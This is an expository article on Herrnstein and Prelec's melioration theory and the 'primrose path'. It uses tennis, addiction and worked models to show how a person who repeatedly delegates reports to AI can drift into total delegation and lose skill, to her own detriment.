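# The primrose path to total AI delegation: choosing the better option each time when skill depends on practice

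## Repeated choices whose value depends on how often they are made

In the theory of choice, a primrose path is a series of decisions in which a person picks the better option each time but ends up with a worse division of effort than another that was available throughout. Richard Herrnstein, a psychologist at Harvard, and Drazen Prelec, a behavioral economist at MIT, developed the idea in the late 1980s and early 1990s to explain overwork, addiction and other habits that people regret even as they continue them. A primrose path requires a repeated choice between options whose value changes with how often the person has recently picked them. Deciding whether to do a task oneself or hand it to an AI system is a repeated choice, and to the extent that skill depends on practice, the value of the options also changes with past choices.

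Suppose an analyst has to produce a short report every few days. Each time, she compares how good the report would be, for the effort it takes, if she wrote it herself or if she had an AI system write it and checked the result. She then chooses whichever option looks better that day. She never decides what fraction of her reports AI should write, but that fraction matters because an analyst who writes four reports out of five stays in practice, and one who writes one in twenty probably doesn't. Her individual choices determine the fraction, which then affects how the two options compare the next time.

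In *Rational Choice Theory* (1990), Herrnstein called decisions of this sort distributed choice, a term he shared with Prelec. Many separate decisions together determine how often a person chooses each option. Herrnstein wrote that nobody decides at one moment to become a glutton or an alcoholic; such failings "creep up on us insidiously" through many minor choices, a lot of them barely blameworthy. In *Melioration*, Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) gave less serious examples, such as how often people exercise, how hard they work at a free-lance job and how much they save or spend on lottery tickets. They observed that people's complaints about their own choices tend to be about decisions of this kind. For example, someone who says he works too hard is rarely referring to one particular day.

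LibreTexts' *Behavioral Economics*, an online textbook, adds another condition to the definition, that the satisfaction a choice gives now depends on past decisions. For example, a person might keep choosing between television and a video game, and each grows more or less enjoyable with use. It helps to keep that condition separate, because a choice can be repeated without meeting it. A person who can take $10 or $5 every morning makes a repeated choice, but the $10 is worth $10 however often she has taken it, so she does best by always taking the better option. That strategy can cause trouble only when an option has a rate-dependent return, meaning that its value per choice changes with how often the person has recently chosen it.

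### Matching and melioration

Herrnstein came to the problem from the animal laboratory and from a regularity that psychologists call the matching law: the proportion of choices that go to an option matches the proportion of all rewards that come from it. If an animal or a person chooses two options B₁ and B₂ times and gets total rewards R₁ and R₂ from them, the law is

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂).

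Rearranging gives R₁/B₁ = R₂/B₂, so the average reward per choice is the same for both options. Herrnstein counted several hundred experiments, mainly on animals, in which choices approximately fit this equation.

The matching law holds trivially if the chooser never picks the second option, because B₂ and R₂ are then both zero and each side of the equation equals 1. An analyst who delegates every report gets all her value from delegated reports, so her choices conform to the law whatever those reports are worth and whatever her own would have been worth.

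The matching law describes where behavior settles, and Herrnstein and his colleagues proposed melioration as the process by which it gets there. A chooser who meliorates shifts toward whichever option currently has the higher average value and ignores how the shift will change later values. She stops shifting when the options she still uses have equal averages, or when she uses only one option. Maximization means choosing the allocation with the highest overall value, but a meliorator never compares allocations. She still ends up maximizing when the values are fixed, as with the $10 and the $5.

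Herrnstein thought that the theory of rational choice is correct as advice to maximize, but that economists are wrong to treat it as a description of how people actually choose.

### The tennis player

Herrnstein's clearest illustration is a tennis player whose opponent has come to the net. She can lob the ball over his head or hit a passing shot beside him. Both shots work better as a surprise, especially the lob. In Herrnstein's example, a lob wins the point with probability 0.9 when the opponent doesn't expect it and 0.1 when he fully expects it. A passing shot wins with probability 0.4 when unexpected and 0.3 when fully expected. The opponent's expectations depend only on the mix of shots the player has used lately.

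Write p for the recent share of lobs, and let the effect of surprise change in a straight line between the extremes. The chances of winning the point are then

lob: 0.9 − 0.8p

passing shot: 0.3 + 0.1p.

The passing shot improves as p rises because an opponent who sees many lobs comes to expect another. A player who meliorates will lob more as long as lobs win more often. She stops shifting toward lobs at p = 2/3, where 0.9 − 0.8p = 0.3 + 0.1p and both shots win about 37% of the time. If she drifts above two thirds, passing shots do better and she drifts back, so the mix is stable. The mix also fits the matching law, since two thirds of her shots are lobs and lobs win two thirds of her points.

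Her overall success, though, is

p(0.9 − 0.8p) + (1 − p)(0.3 + 0.1p) = 0.3 + 0.7p − 0.9p²,

and this is highest at p = 0.7/1.8, just under 39% lobs (Herrnstein, working from his graph, puts it near 40%). There she wins about 44 points in a hundred. The meliorator gives up some seven points in every hundred, about 16% of what she could have won, and she does so while always switching to the shot that is doing better.

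The better mix looks wrong to someone playing the game. At 39% lobs, a lob wins 59% of the time and a passing shot only 34%, so the player has to hit the weaker shot more than half the time. Herrnstein posed this problem to many people, including devotees of rational choice. Almost everyone who answered proposed using whichever shot was currently more effective. Nobody noticed unprompted that this might fall well short of the best result, and many were still puzzled after he explained it. These informal conversations are weak evidence, but the idea of choosing the currently more effective shot does come very easily.

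### Average value and the value of one more choice

The player goes wrong in the quantity she compares. She looks at averages, points per lob against points per passing shot. What she needs is the value of one more lob, and that includes whatever the extra lob does to all her other shots. Economists call it the marginal value. As the share of lobs rises, overall success changes at the rate

(lob − passing shot) − 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p),

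where the bracket holds the gap between the two averages. The term −0.8p is the harm that more lobbing does to the lobs she already plays, because the opponent now expects them a little more. The last term is the small help it gives her passing shots. At two thirds lobs the bracket is zero and the side effects come to about −0.53 and +0.03. One more lob in a hundred shots therefore costs her half a point, at the very mix where the two shots look equally good. At 39% lobs the bracket is 0.25, the side effects are −0.31 and +0.06, and the sum is zero, which is why she can't improve on it.

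So checking whether choosers respond to marginal values at all is a fair test of maximization. Prelec (1982) argued that insensitivity to marginal variables counts against the hypothesis that animals maximize their rate of reward, and against more general theories on which they maximize value.

*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) calls these neglected side effects internalities. An internality is an effect of a person's choice on herself that she ignores or underweighs, whereas an externality is an effect on somebody else, such as factory smoke that drifts over the neighbors. She may not know about the effect, she may know about it but not how to respond, or she may understand it but care too little because it is delayed or hard to see.

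Herrnstein and colleagues also describe degrees of this neglect, using the example of a diner who gets caviar and hamburgers for free. She enjoys hamburger the same amount however often she eats it, but enjoys caviar less the more often she eats it. A maximizer limits her caviar so that she always enjoys it more than hamburger, while a meliorator eats caviar until she enjoys it no more than hamburger. In the two-period version, the condition for the right amount of caviar in the first period has one term for the pleasure it adds now and another for its effect on later pleasure. Herrnstein and colleagues multiply the later term by a weight, μ. A diner with μ = 1 maximizes, one with μ = 0 meliorates, and one with μ in between gives some weight to the effect on her later pleasure, but too little.

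The same weight fits the tennis example. If the player counts the side effects of her lobs at μ times their true size, she settles at

p = (0.6 + 0.1μ) / (0.9 + 0.9μ),

which gives two thirds for μ = 0 and 39% for μ = 1. At μ = 0.5 she plays 48% lobs and loses less than one point in a hundred, against seven for the pure meliorator. Half the foresight removes eight ninths of the loss! That is a comforting result, but it depends on the shape of these curves, where melioration comes to rest at a mixture and a small correction moves the mixture a little. It needn't hold where melioration runs all the way to one option.

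Herrnstein and colleagues thought melioration, in the form they gave it, was "clearly inadequate" as a general theory of human choice. People sometimes do consider the indirect effects of their choices, as when they stay off drugs for fear of addiction or fast during the day to enjoy dinner more. The researchers thought the question worth asking was when people give these effects their full weight.

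### Two patterns of regret

The tennis player at least ends up using both shots. Herrnstein and Prelec singled out two cases that should produce errors people complain about. They predicted that people would do too little of any activity whose average return rises as they do it more often, and too much of any activity whose value depends on how often they do it in an addiction-like way.

Learning an instrument is a plausible case of rising returns. Suppose an evening at the piano is worth 2 to someone who never plays and 8 to someone who plays every evening, with a steady rise in between, while an evening of television is always worth 4. The person who never plays compares 2 with 4 and watches television every night. If she played every evening, each would eventually be worth 8, but she would first have to play through evenings worth less than television, and those are the only ones she can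 choose now. A neighbor with identical tastes who already plays on half his evenings gets 5 from the piano, so he plays more, until he plays every night. Both choose the better option each evening, yet he ends up with twice as much value per evening as she does.

Herrnstein and colleagues use overwork as their example of the addiction-like link, and credit the analysis to Herrnstein and Prelec's articles of 1991 and 1992. Long hours damage a person's relations with family and friends. Time with them then gives less pleasure, so work looks better by comparison and the person works more. Paradoxically, the more harm the habit has done, the more likely the person is to give it still more time, until melioration reaches equilibrium.

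Overwork differs from eating too much caviar in that it also makes the alternative worse. Eating too much caviar makes caviar less enjoyable, and this limits the habit, because the diner goes back to hamburger once caviar is the worse of the two. Overwork may well make work less enjoyable too, and if that were its only effect, the workaholic would go home earlier. But it also makes evenings at home less enjoyable, which keeps postponing the point at which going home becomes the more attractive choice.

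### Addiction and the primrose path

The idea of the primrose path was originally applied to drinking and drug use. In its description of *The Matching Law*, a volume of Herrnstein's work, the bookseller Schweitzer Online presents the "primrose path hypothesis" as an explanation of alcohol and narcotic addiction. Herrnstein and Prelec also wrote a chapter on the subject, "A theory of addiction", in 1992.

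Herrnstein's 1990 article contains a version of the model, adapted from a working paper with Prelec, in which a person chooses between two commodities. The addictive one loses value per unit as she consumes more of it. The other, which can stand for everything else in her life, gains value as she chooses it more often, but declines too above some high rate. Herrnstein marks three allocations on the graph. Melioration settles at A, where the addictive commodity predominates. B has the highest overall value and includes a small amount of the addictive commodity. C is complete abstinence, which is worse than B but better than A.

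For Herrnstein, the ranking of C above A makes this a picture of addiction. A person at A would be better off if somebody took the addictive option away. This is hard to explain with ordinary rational choice theory, since a rational chooser can always ignore an option she doesn't want. Staying at B is difficult because the addictive commodity is far more rewarding there than its competitor, so anyone who chooses by current returns will take more of it. Treatment often consists of total prohibition, and Herrnstein's explanation is that a person who never indulges never experiences those higher returns.

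Heyman (1996), in *Resolving the contradictions of addiction*, stated the mechanism more briefly. Repeated use of an addictive drug lowers the future value of both the drug and competing activities. How often a person does something depends on its value relative to the alternatives, not on its absolute value. Drug use can therefore rise even as the drug becomes less rewarding.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, let d be the share of a person's recent evenings spent drinking. An evening of drinking is worth 12 − 7.5d to him, and any other evening is worth 6 − 5d.

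| Share of evenings spent drinking | Value of an evening of drinking | Value of any other evening | Average over all evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 20% | 10.5 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 8.25 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| 100% | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

In every row drinking is the better choice for that evening. By the last row it has lost more than half its value, but a man there who thinks about staying sober is comparing 4.5 with 1, where he once compared 12 with 6. Drinking has gone from twice as good as the alternative to four and a half times as good, and his life as a whole has gone from 6 to 4.5. One sober evening won't help him, because the value of sober evenings recovers only as his recent share of drinking falls. The best he could have done, one evening in five, lay on his way. He passed it without any sign that this was the place to stop. (In Herrnstein's graph the two curves cross before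 drinking takes over completely, so his addict keeps some other activities. With these numbers nothing else survives.)

Which option looks better depends on the comparison the drinker makes, which Heyman called the frame of reference. The payoffs favor excessive use in a local frame, which compares the second and third columns within one row of the table, but controlled use in a global frame, which compares rows down the last column. Heyman used the change from a global frame to a local one to explain relapse and other features of addiction that look compulsive.

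This theory of addiction is disputed. Heyman offered it to reconcile findings that neither the disease model nor learning models handle alone, and he later wrote a book along the same lines. Kurti and Dallery (2012), in *Review of Heyman's Addiction*, called the book's central view, that addiction is a voluntary and self-destructive choice rather than a chronic brain disease, important "albeit controversial". Even if the model is quite wrong about heroin, a person who chooses by current averages, in a setting where choosing one option reduces the value of the other, can still end up badly off by picking the better option each time. Whether the model applies to any other activity depends on whether the activity has that structure and whether people choose in that way.

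### When the AI does what the user asks

The analyst can end up delegating a share of her reports that she would not have picked from a list of possible shares, even if every delegated report is honest and competent and she judges correctly each time which option is better that day. This can happen if writing fewer reports makes her a worse writer and a worse judge of the system's reports. Each delegation takes a little practice away from her later self, and she doesn't count this when she compares the two options. The loss would come from her own sequence of choices, unlike the harms in many worries about AI, which come from systems that deceive their users or pursue aims of their own. Better behavior by the AI doesn't restore the lost practice. A more capable system makes delegation more attractive on each occasion, but doesn't necessarily make total delegation worth having.

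*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden seizure of power by AI, as AI systems replace human labor and judgment one step at a time. Much of that argument depends on competition, because a firm or a government that keeps slower and more expensive humans in a role risks falling behind one that doesn't. The analyst has no competitor, but she may still delegate too much. An internality is thus a second route to excessive delegation, and it would remain if the competitive pressure went away. This is a much smaller claim than the paper's, since the analyst's loss falls on her. To conclude that many such losses would lead to a loss of collective control, one must also assume that people's influence over their institutions depends on the skills they are giving up.

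How much she ends up delegating depends on which option delegation makes less valuable. If it mostly reduces the value of further delegation, as each lob makes later lobs less effective, she will stop at a mix of delegating and writing reports herself, though probably with too much delegation. If it mostly reduces the value of her own reports, she is closer to the drinker in the table, and each report she delegates makes delegating the next one more attractive.

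## When always taking the better option ends in total delegation

To find where the analyst stops, one needs to know how the value of each option changes as she delegates more. Let x be the share of her reports that she hands to AI, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Her own value, S(x), is the average value of a report she writes herself when she delegates the share x. It falls as x rises because she practices less. The AI value, A(x), is the average value of a delegated report at that share. Both values are net of her effort, including the effort of checking the AI's work, so she can compare them directly. Her overall value, W(x), is the average over all her reports:

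W(x) = (1 − x)S(x) + xA(x).

Herrnstein and Prelec analyzed other kinds of distributed choice in these terms, and *A Characterization of Melioration in Game Theoretic Frameworks* (Apesteguia, 2001) restated their model formally. Neither work is about AI. The equations, proofs and numbers for delegation below are this reference's own derivations from the model.

In Apesteguia's version, the share is based on recent choices, such as the last ten. Skill at writing reports surely fades more slowly than that, so here S(x) is the level her own reports settle at if she keeps delegating the share x.

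### What she compares and what she leaves out

A meliorator delegates more whenever A(x) is greater than S(x). As x rises, however, her overall value changes at the rate

W′(x) = [A(x) − S(x)] + [(1 − x)S′(x) + xA′(x)],

where S′ and A′ are the rates at which the two values change with x. The first bracket is the AI's lead, which is what she gains on a report by delegating it. The other bracket is the internality, the effect of a little more delegation on all her other reports. She still writes a share 1 − x of them herself, and those get worse as she loses practice. She already delegates a share x, and those may get better or worse too. A maximizer looks at the sum of the two brackets and stops when it reaches zero. A meliorator looks only at the lead.

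If delegation lowers both values, the internality is negative and she is always too ready to delegate. She may still stop at a mixture, as the tennis player did, but she ends up delegating everything if A(x) stays above S(x) at every share from her starting point up to 1.

The matching law holds trivially when a person uses only one option, so Apesteguia adds a stability condition that melioration must bring the person back after a small experiment with another allocation. Suppose the AI writes better reports than the analyst whatever share of them she delegates. If she has never delegated anything, one trial report is enough to start her delegating. If she delegates everything and then writes one report herself, she finds it worse than the AI's and goes back to delegating. Delegating nothing is therefore unstable and delegating everything is stable, regardless of which is better for her.

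### When the AI is equally good however much she delegates

Falling skill may look like enough to make total delegation a mistake. It isn't, at least for someone who starts with her skill intact.

Suppose that a delegated report is always worth the same amount, a, regardless of her skill and of how many reports she delegates. Since her own value falls with delegation, S(x) is less than S(0) at any share above zero. For every mixed allocation, then,

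W(x) = (1 − x)S(x) + xa < (1 − x)S(0) + xa ≤ the larger of S(0) and a.

The last step holds because a weighted average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one. Her overall value is S(0) with no delegation and a with total delegation, so every mixed allocation is worse than the better extreme. This is true however steeply her skill falls and whatever the shape of the curve.

An analyst who has never delegated starts only if a is greater than S(0), and in that case total delegation is the best allocation available. She will forget how to write reports, but this does not reduce W, which excludes any value the skill has for other purposes. Pocket calculators are roughly like this. A person who has forgotten long division still gets the right answer from the calculator, so it would be odd to advise her to do a quarter of her divisions by hand.

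The same argument works if the AI value rises with delegation, perhaps because she gets better at using the system. Then A(x) is never greater than A(1), so W(x) can't exceed the larger of S(0) and A(1), which are again the values of no delegation and total delegation. A primrose path that starts from no delegation therefore requires the AI value to fall at some point as delegation increases, and so does any case in which a mixture is the best allocation.

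*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), which models workers who choose how much effort to put in alongside an AI assistant, also separates the loss of skill from the loss of output. In the model, AI assistance is a perfect substitute for effort, so more assistance leads to less effort and less skill. Specifically, for any two levels of assistance, a worker with the lower level is at least as likely in the long run to exceed any given skill level as a worker with the higher one. The paper gives further conditions that are sufficient for productivity to fall as well, including a high enough rate of forgetting.

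Even when the AI's value is constant, someone who is already out of practice can end up delegating everything. Suppose an analyst who delegates a share x of her reports eventually produces reports worth S(x) = 10 − 10x herself, while every delegated report is worth 7. The two are equal at x = 0.3. If she delegates less than that, her own reports are better, so she writes more of them until she delegates none and gets 10 per report. If a busy season pushes her to 40% for long enough, the value of her own reports falls to 6. The AI's reports are now better, so she delegates more until she delegates everything and gets 7. A newcomer who never had the skill also ends up delegating everything.

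She would find it hard to discover her mistake, because cutting back a little from total delegation makes her worse off. Her overall value is 6.4 when she delegates 40%, falls to about 5.8 at 65%, and then climbs to 7 at total delegation. She would have to cut back to roughly a third before she was better off than at total delegation. Mixtures with very little delegation do beat total delegation here, but, as the proof shows, they don't beat writing all the reports herself.

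### Why the value of a delegated report would fall

There are two reasons to expect A(x) to fall. One is that the analyst will delegate easy tasks first if she can tell which reports the AI handles well. She delegates the routine monthly summary before the report on a merger with unusual accounts, so the average delegated report becomes harder as she delegates more, even if neither she nor the AI changes.

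The other reason is that using AI well takes skill. An analyst has to specify what the report should cover, notice a figure that can't be right and throw out a plausible paragraph that misses the point. She may get worse at all of this if she no longer writes reports herself. If so, each time she delegates a report, she slightly lowers the value of every report she delegates later, including the easy ones.

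How fast must the AI value fall for total delegation to be a mistake? At x = 1 the term (1 − x)S′(x) disappears, because she no longer writes any reports for her loss of practice to damage. What remains is

W′(1) = A(1) − S(1) + A′(1).

If this is negative, a little less delegation would make her better off. If she takes back one report in a hundred, she loses the AI's lead, A(1) − S(1), on that report. Each of the other 99 improves by about one hundredth of the rate at which the AI value was falling. That improvement is small, but it can outweigh the loss because it applies to nearly all her reports.

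A meliorator stays at total delegation as long as the AI's lead there is positive. So she stays there by mistake whenever

0 < A(1) − S(1) < −A′(1).

She can see the middle term when she compares the two options, but she could learn the right-hand term only by changing her share and waiting.

The test detects only whether a *small* step back would help. When a delegated report is always worth 7, the test gives 7 − 0 + 0, which is positive, even though the analyst could have had 10 by not delegating at all.

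### A worked example

Let the analyst's own value again be S(x) = 10 − 10x, so that she is worth 10 per report in full practice and nothing after she has stopped writing altogether. Let the AI value be

A(x) = k + S(x) − 10x = k + 10 − 20x.

Here k is the part of the AI's worth that needs no skill from the user. The term S(x) is there because her judgment improves delegated reports as much as her own, and −10x is there because easy reports go first. The form comes from the production function of Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, a model of AI use and the loss of skill, with skill set to its long-run level for each share. The numbers are invented. Putting the two values together gives

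W(x) = 10 + (k − 10)x − 10x².

With k = 15, the values are as follows.

| Share delegated, x | Own value, S | AI value, A | AI's lead, A − S | Internality | Overall value, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 25 | 15 | −10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 20 | 12.5 | −12.5 | 10.625 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 15 | 10 | −15 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 10 | 7.5 | −17.5 | 8.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | −20 | 5 |

The AI is better in every row, so a meliorator delegates more at every step and ends at total delegation with an overall value of 5, half of what she had before she delegated anything. She would do best by delegating a quarter of her reports, for an overall value of 10.625. At that point a delegated report is worth 20 and one she writes herself is worth 7.5, so she needs some discipline (or a charge on each delegated report) to keep writing the other three quarters.

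The AI's lead shrinks from 15 to 5 along the way, so delegation gradually loses its appeal, whereas drink became more appealing to the drinker relative to everything else. The analyst still ends up delegating everything because the lead never reaches zero.

The table also leaves out time. Skill fades gradually, which makes the mistake easier to make. If she switched from no delegation to total delegation overnight, her skill would still be 10, and each delegated report would be worth 15 + 10 − 10 = 15, so on the first day she would be 50% better off than before. That value would then fall toward 5 as her skill faded. Anyone who tested total delegation for a week and compared it with the week before would probably recommend it.

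Whether total delegation is a mistake depends on k.

| k | Where melioration stops | Overall value there | Best allocation | Best overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Mixture, x = k/10 | 10 − k | No delegation | 10 |
| 10 to 20 | Total delegation | k − 10, worse than no delegation | Mixture, x = (k − 10)/20 | 10 + (k − 10)²/40 |
| 20 to 30 | Total delegation | k − 10, better than no delegation | Mixture, x = (k − 10)/20 | 10 + (k − 10)²/40 |
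| 30 and above | Total delegation | k − 10 | Total delegation | k − 10 |

The boundary cases are ties. At k = 20, for instance, total delegation and no delegation are both worth 10.

Below k = 10, a better AI eventually leaves the meliorator worse off, by one point for each point added to k. At k = 4 she delegates 40% of her reports and gets 6. If an upgrade raises k to 8, she benefits at first, but she ends up delegating 80% and getting 2. She keeps delegating more until a delegated report is worth no more than one of her own, and by then her own are worth very little.

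The meliorator's overall value falls to its minimum of zero at k = 10. Further improvements in the AI then help her, since she already delegates everything and has no more skill to lose. But k has to reach 20 before she is back to the value of 10 she had without any AI. Someone who only looked at AI systems with k above 10 would see each improvement make her better off, and could easily miss that she would have been better off with no AI until k reached 20.

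The loss from melioration shrinks quickly as k rises further. Once she delegates everything, she falls short of the best mixture by (30 − k)²/40. This shortfall is 5.625 at k = 15 but only 0.625 at k = 25, where total delegation gives her 15 and the best mixture 15.625. So total delegation can be worse than a mixed allocation by an amount hardly worth acting on. The serious losses in this example occur when k is between about 5 and 20, where the AI is good enough to attract her but not to replace what she loses.

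### A little foresight may change nothing

For the tennis player, half the proper foresight removed eight ninths of the loss. Total delegation is harder to correct. If the analyst gives the internality the weight μ from Herrnstein and colleagues (0 for pure melioration, 1 for maximization), she stops where the AI's lead equals μ times the internality's size:

k − 10x = μ(10 + 10x), or x = (k − 10μ)/(10 + 10μ).

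When the formula gives 1 or more, she delegates everything. With k = 15, this happens for any μ up to 0.25, so an analyst who gives the side effects a fifth of their true importance behaves like one who has never thought about them. Above 0.25, she starts to write some reports herself. At μ = 0.5, she delegates two thirds of her reports and gets about 8.9, which removes roughly 69% of the loss.

The reason is that at total delegation the AI still leads by 5, so a consideration worth less than 5 can't change her choice. This lead grows with k, so she needs more foresight to resist a better AI. With k = 25, even an analyst who gives the internality 70% of its proper weight delegates everything, though by then she loses little by doing so.

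### How much skill has to disappear

It is a harsh assumption that the analyst's own value falls to zero. People who stop doing something usually keep part of the skill, and she may get some practice just from reading the AI's drafts. Suppose that total delegation costs her c points out of 10, so that S(x) = 10 − cx. The AI value is still k + S(x) − 10x. Then

W(x) = 10 + (k − c)x − 10x².

The AI's lead is k − 10x, as before. It doesn't depend on c, because lost skill lowers the value of her own reports and delegated ones by the same amount. So a meliorator delegates the same share whether she loses all her skill or only a tenth of it. She still reaches total delegation at k = 10.

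The value of c determines how bad total delegation is. Total delegation is worse than no delegation when k is between 10 and 10 + c, and it becomes the best allocation at k = 20 + c. If half her skill survives (c = 5), these thresholds are 15 and 25. At k = 15, she then ends up with 10 per report, the same as without AI, while the best mixture would give her 12.5.

When c = 0, a meliorator's skill never fades, yet with k between 10 and 20 she still delegates everything when a mixture would be better. Her mistake comes from judging the hard reports by the AI's average, which the easy ones raise, rather than from lost practice.

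### Looking at the next task instead of the average

This suggests an objection to the whole derivation. When the analyst has a difficult merger report to write, she can ask whether the AI would do *this* report better than she would, so the quality of the average delegated report seems irrelevant. People often seem to choose this way, and it removes part of the error.

To see how much, we can rank her reports from the one the AI handles best, at position y = 0, to the one it handles worst, at y = 1, assuming they differ only in how well the AI does them. In the running example, a delegated report at position y is worth k + S(x) − 20y. The average over the first x of them is k + S(x) − 10x, which is the AI value used above. But the next report, at position x, is worth only k + S(x) − 20x if she delegates it and S(x) if she writes it herself, so the AI's lead is k − 20x.

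An analyst who compares these two numbers stops at x = k/20. She still ignores what delegation does to her later skill, but she no longer gives the AI a report that she would do better herself. With k = 15, she stops at 0.75 and gets 8.125. She reaches total delegation only when k is at least 20.

| k | Best overall value | Value if she compares next tasks (share) | Value if she compares averages (share) |
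|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 8.125 (0.25) | 5 (0.5) |
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 (0.5) | 0 (1) |
| 15 | 10.625 | 8.125 (0.75) | 5 (1) |
| 20 | 12.5 | 10 (1) | 10 (1) |
| 25 | 15.625 | 15 (1) | 15 (1) |
| 30 | 20 | 20 (1) | 20 (1) |

Much of the objection is therefore right. In this example, an analyst who looks at the next task never ends up delegating everything when that is worse than delegating nothing. Of the 5.625 points that the averaging analyst loses at k = 15, only 2.5 come from ignoring the effect on skill, and the other 3.125 come from comparing averages.

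Even so, she does worse than she would have without AI for every k between 0 and 20, and at k = 10 she loses a quarter of her original value. For k between 20 and 30, she delegates everything when a mixture would have been better.

Researchers who studied animal behavior already knew the difference between the two comparisons. *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function* (Prelec, 1982) describes a repeated choice between two options, A and B. Option A pays with probability 0.03 every time. For option B, a reward becomes available with probability 0.02 on each trial and then waits until the person picks B, so B becomes more likely to pay the longer it goes unpicked. The best strategy is to pick A twelve times and then B once, which earns 4.55 rewards per hundred trials. Always picking the option more likely to pay on the next trial leads to strict alternation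 and earns 3.48. Dividing choices so that both options give the same average reward per choice earns 3.00.

In both Prelec's example and the analyst's, looking at the next choice does better than comparing averages but falls well short of the best. It recovers about a third of the avoidable loss in Prelec's example and a little over half in the analyst's at k = 15. Prelec thought all three rules had some initial plausibility and none could be ruled out as a description of what a person would do.

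The literature on melioration isn't entirely consistent about which comparison drives choice. Herrnstein wrote that it is a comparison of average returns. But in the two-period equations of Herrnstein and colleagues, the meliorator chooses by what one more unit adds now, which makes her much closer to the analyst who looks at the next task.

The objection also depends on the analyst delegating easy reports first, as she does in the running example. That order is the only reason the next report is worse than the average delegated one. If the AI value falls because she is losing her judgment, it falls equally for all reports, so the next one is as good as the average and she learns nothing new by looking at it.

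For k = 15, the curves are S = 10 − 10x and A = 25 − 20x. The fall in the AI value could come from the order of tasks, from lost skill, or from both. In the running example, each accounts for half. If instead all delegated reports are equally hard and each is worth 5 plus twice the analyst's own value, the AI value is 5 + 2(10 − 10x), which is again 25 − 20x, and the whole fall comes from lost skill. If the AI value doesn't depend on her skill, the whole fall comes from the order of tasks. Overall value at each share is the same in all three cases, and so is the behavior of an analyst who compares averages. The cause of the fall affects only an analyst who looks at the next task.

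| Part of the fall in AI value that comes from easy tasks going first | AI value of the next task | Where she stops | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 − 40x | 0.5 | 10 |
| Half | 25 − 30x | 0.75 | 8.125 |
| A quarter | 25 − 25x | 1 | 5 |
| None | 25 − 20x | 1 | 5 |

If easy tasks going first accounts for a quarter of the fall or less, she delegates everything, even though she compares the two options correctly for every report. She ends up where the averaging analyst does, with half of what she started with.

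The order of tasks also seems a weak basis for the averaging version of the story, because the analyst can delegate easy reports first only if she can tell which ones are easy. It would be strange for her to use that knowledge when deciding which reports to delegate but ignore it when deciding how many. She might do this if she relies on a general impression, such as "the AI is better at these reports than I am", or if her office sets one default for all of them. But if she can't tell which reports suit the AI, she delegates them in no particular order, and their order no longer contributes to the fall.

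The argument that she will end up delegating everything, to her detriment, is therefore strongest when the value of AI depends heavily on the user's skill. The two comparisons then give the same answer, and the result requires only that she ignore how today's choice affects her later skill and that the AI stay ahead of her as that skill declines. She doesn't have to make the rather implausible mistake of handing over reports that she can see she would do better.

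## Skill and reliance that feed on each other

The analyst's skill and habits both change gradually, and a change in one can cause a change in the other, as when a busy season tipped her into total delegation. Several models from 2026 describe this feedback, and in most of them the outcome can depend on the starting point.

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) consider a learner who faces many comparable tasks in each short period. She does some herself, delegates the rest, and gets feedback on all of them from an evaluator such as a teacher. Her skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work. The AI's skill, θₐ, is fixed on the same scale. The loss on a task is the squared distance from perfection, which is (1 − θ)² if she does it and (1 − θₐ)² if the AI does. An AI with skill 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 per task, and one with skill 0.8 has a loss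 of 0.04.

### The two equations

If the learner delegates the share x (p in the paper's notation), her skill changes at the rate

θ(1 − θ)[(1 − x)(1 − θ) − Δxθ].

The first term in the square bracket represents learning. She practices on the share 1 − x of the tasks, and the lower her skill, the more she learns from each one. The second term represents forgetting, which grows with the share she delegates, the skill she still has to lose, and a decay rate Δ. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near either end. Huang and Vishnoi describe that factor as a modeling choice, not a claim about how people learn.

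The share she delegates changes at the rate

κx(1 − x)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

The term in square brackets is her loss minus the AI's. She delegates more when it is positive and less when it is negative, and κ sets how quickly she reacts.

Huang and Vishnoi's rule is very close to melioration, though they don't use the term. If value is the negative of loss, the bracket is the AI's lead, A(x) − S(x). They derive the rule from a learner who adjusts x to reduce her current average loss while taking her skill as given, which means she ignores the internality. Since the tasks are comparable, it makes no difference whether she looks at the next task or the average one. The only important difference from melioration is the factor x(1 − x), which means that someone who has never delegated never starts, and someone who delegates everything never tries her own work again.

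Suppose now that an employer fixes the share. Skill stops changing when learning balances forgetting, (1 − x)(1 − θ) = Δxθ, which gives a lasting skill of

θ = (1 − x) / (1 − x + Δx).

This falls from 1 to 0 as x rises. The decline in the analyst's own value, S(x), was assumed earlier, but here it follows from an account of learning and forgetting. With Δ = 1, the formula reduces to 1 − x, the analyst's line 10 − 10x on a different scale. With Δ = 2, more of the loss comes early. A learner who delegates a quarter of her tasks keeps a skill of 0.6, and one who delegates half keeps 0.33.

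At a fixed share, everyone who starts with some skill reaches the same lasting level. A person's history affects that level only when the share responds to performance.

### Two end states and a boundary

Once the share does respond, the model has two stable end states. In one the learner has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other she has no skill and delegates everything. Between them lies a point where nothing changes, because her skill equals the AI's and she delegates exactly the share that sustains that skill. Setting the lasting skill equal to θₐ gives this share as

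x = (1 − θₐ) / (1 − θₐ + Δθₐ).

For Δ = 2, the tipping share is about 0.33 when the AI's skill is 0.5 and about 0.11 when it is 0.8. For Δ = 1 and an AI skill of 0.7, the tipping share is 0.3, the same as for the analyst whose AI always produced reports worth 7.

Mathematicians call such a point a saddle. A few exact starting positions lead to it, but the slightest deviation sends the learner toward one end or the other, so a mixed allocation can't last in this model.

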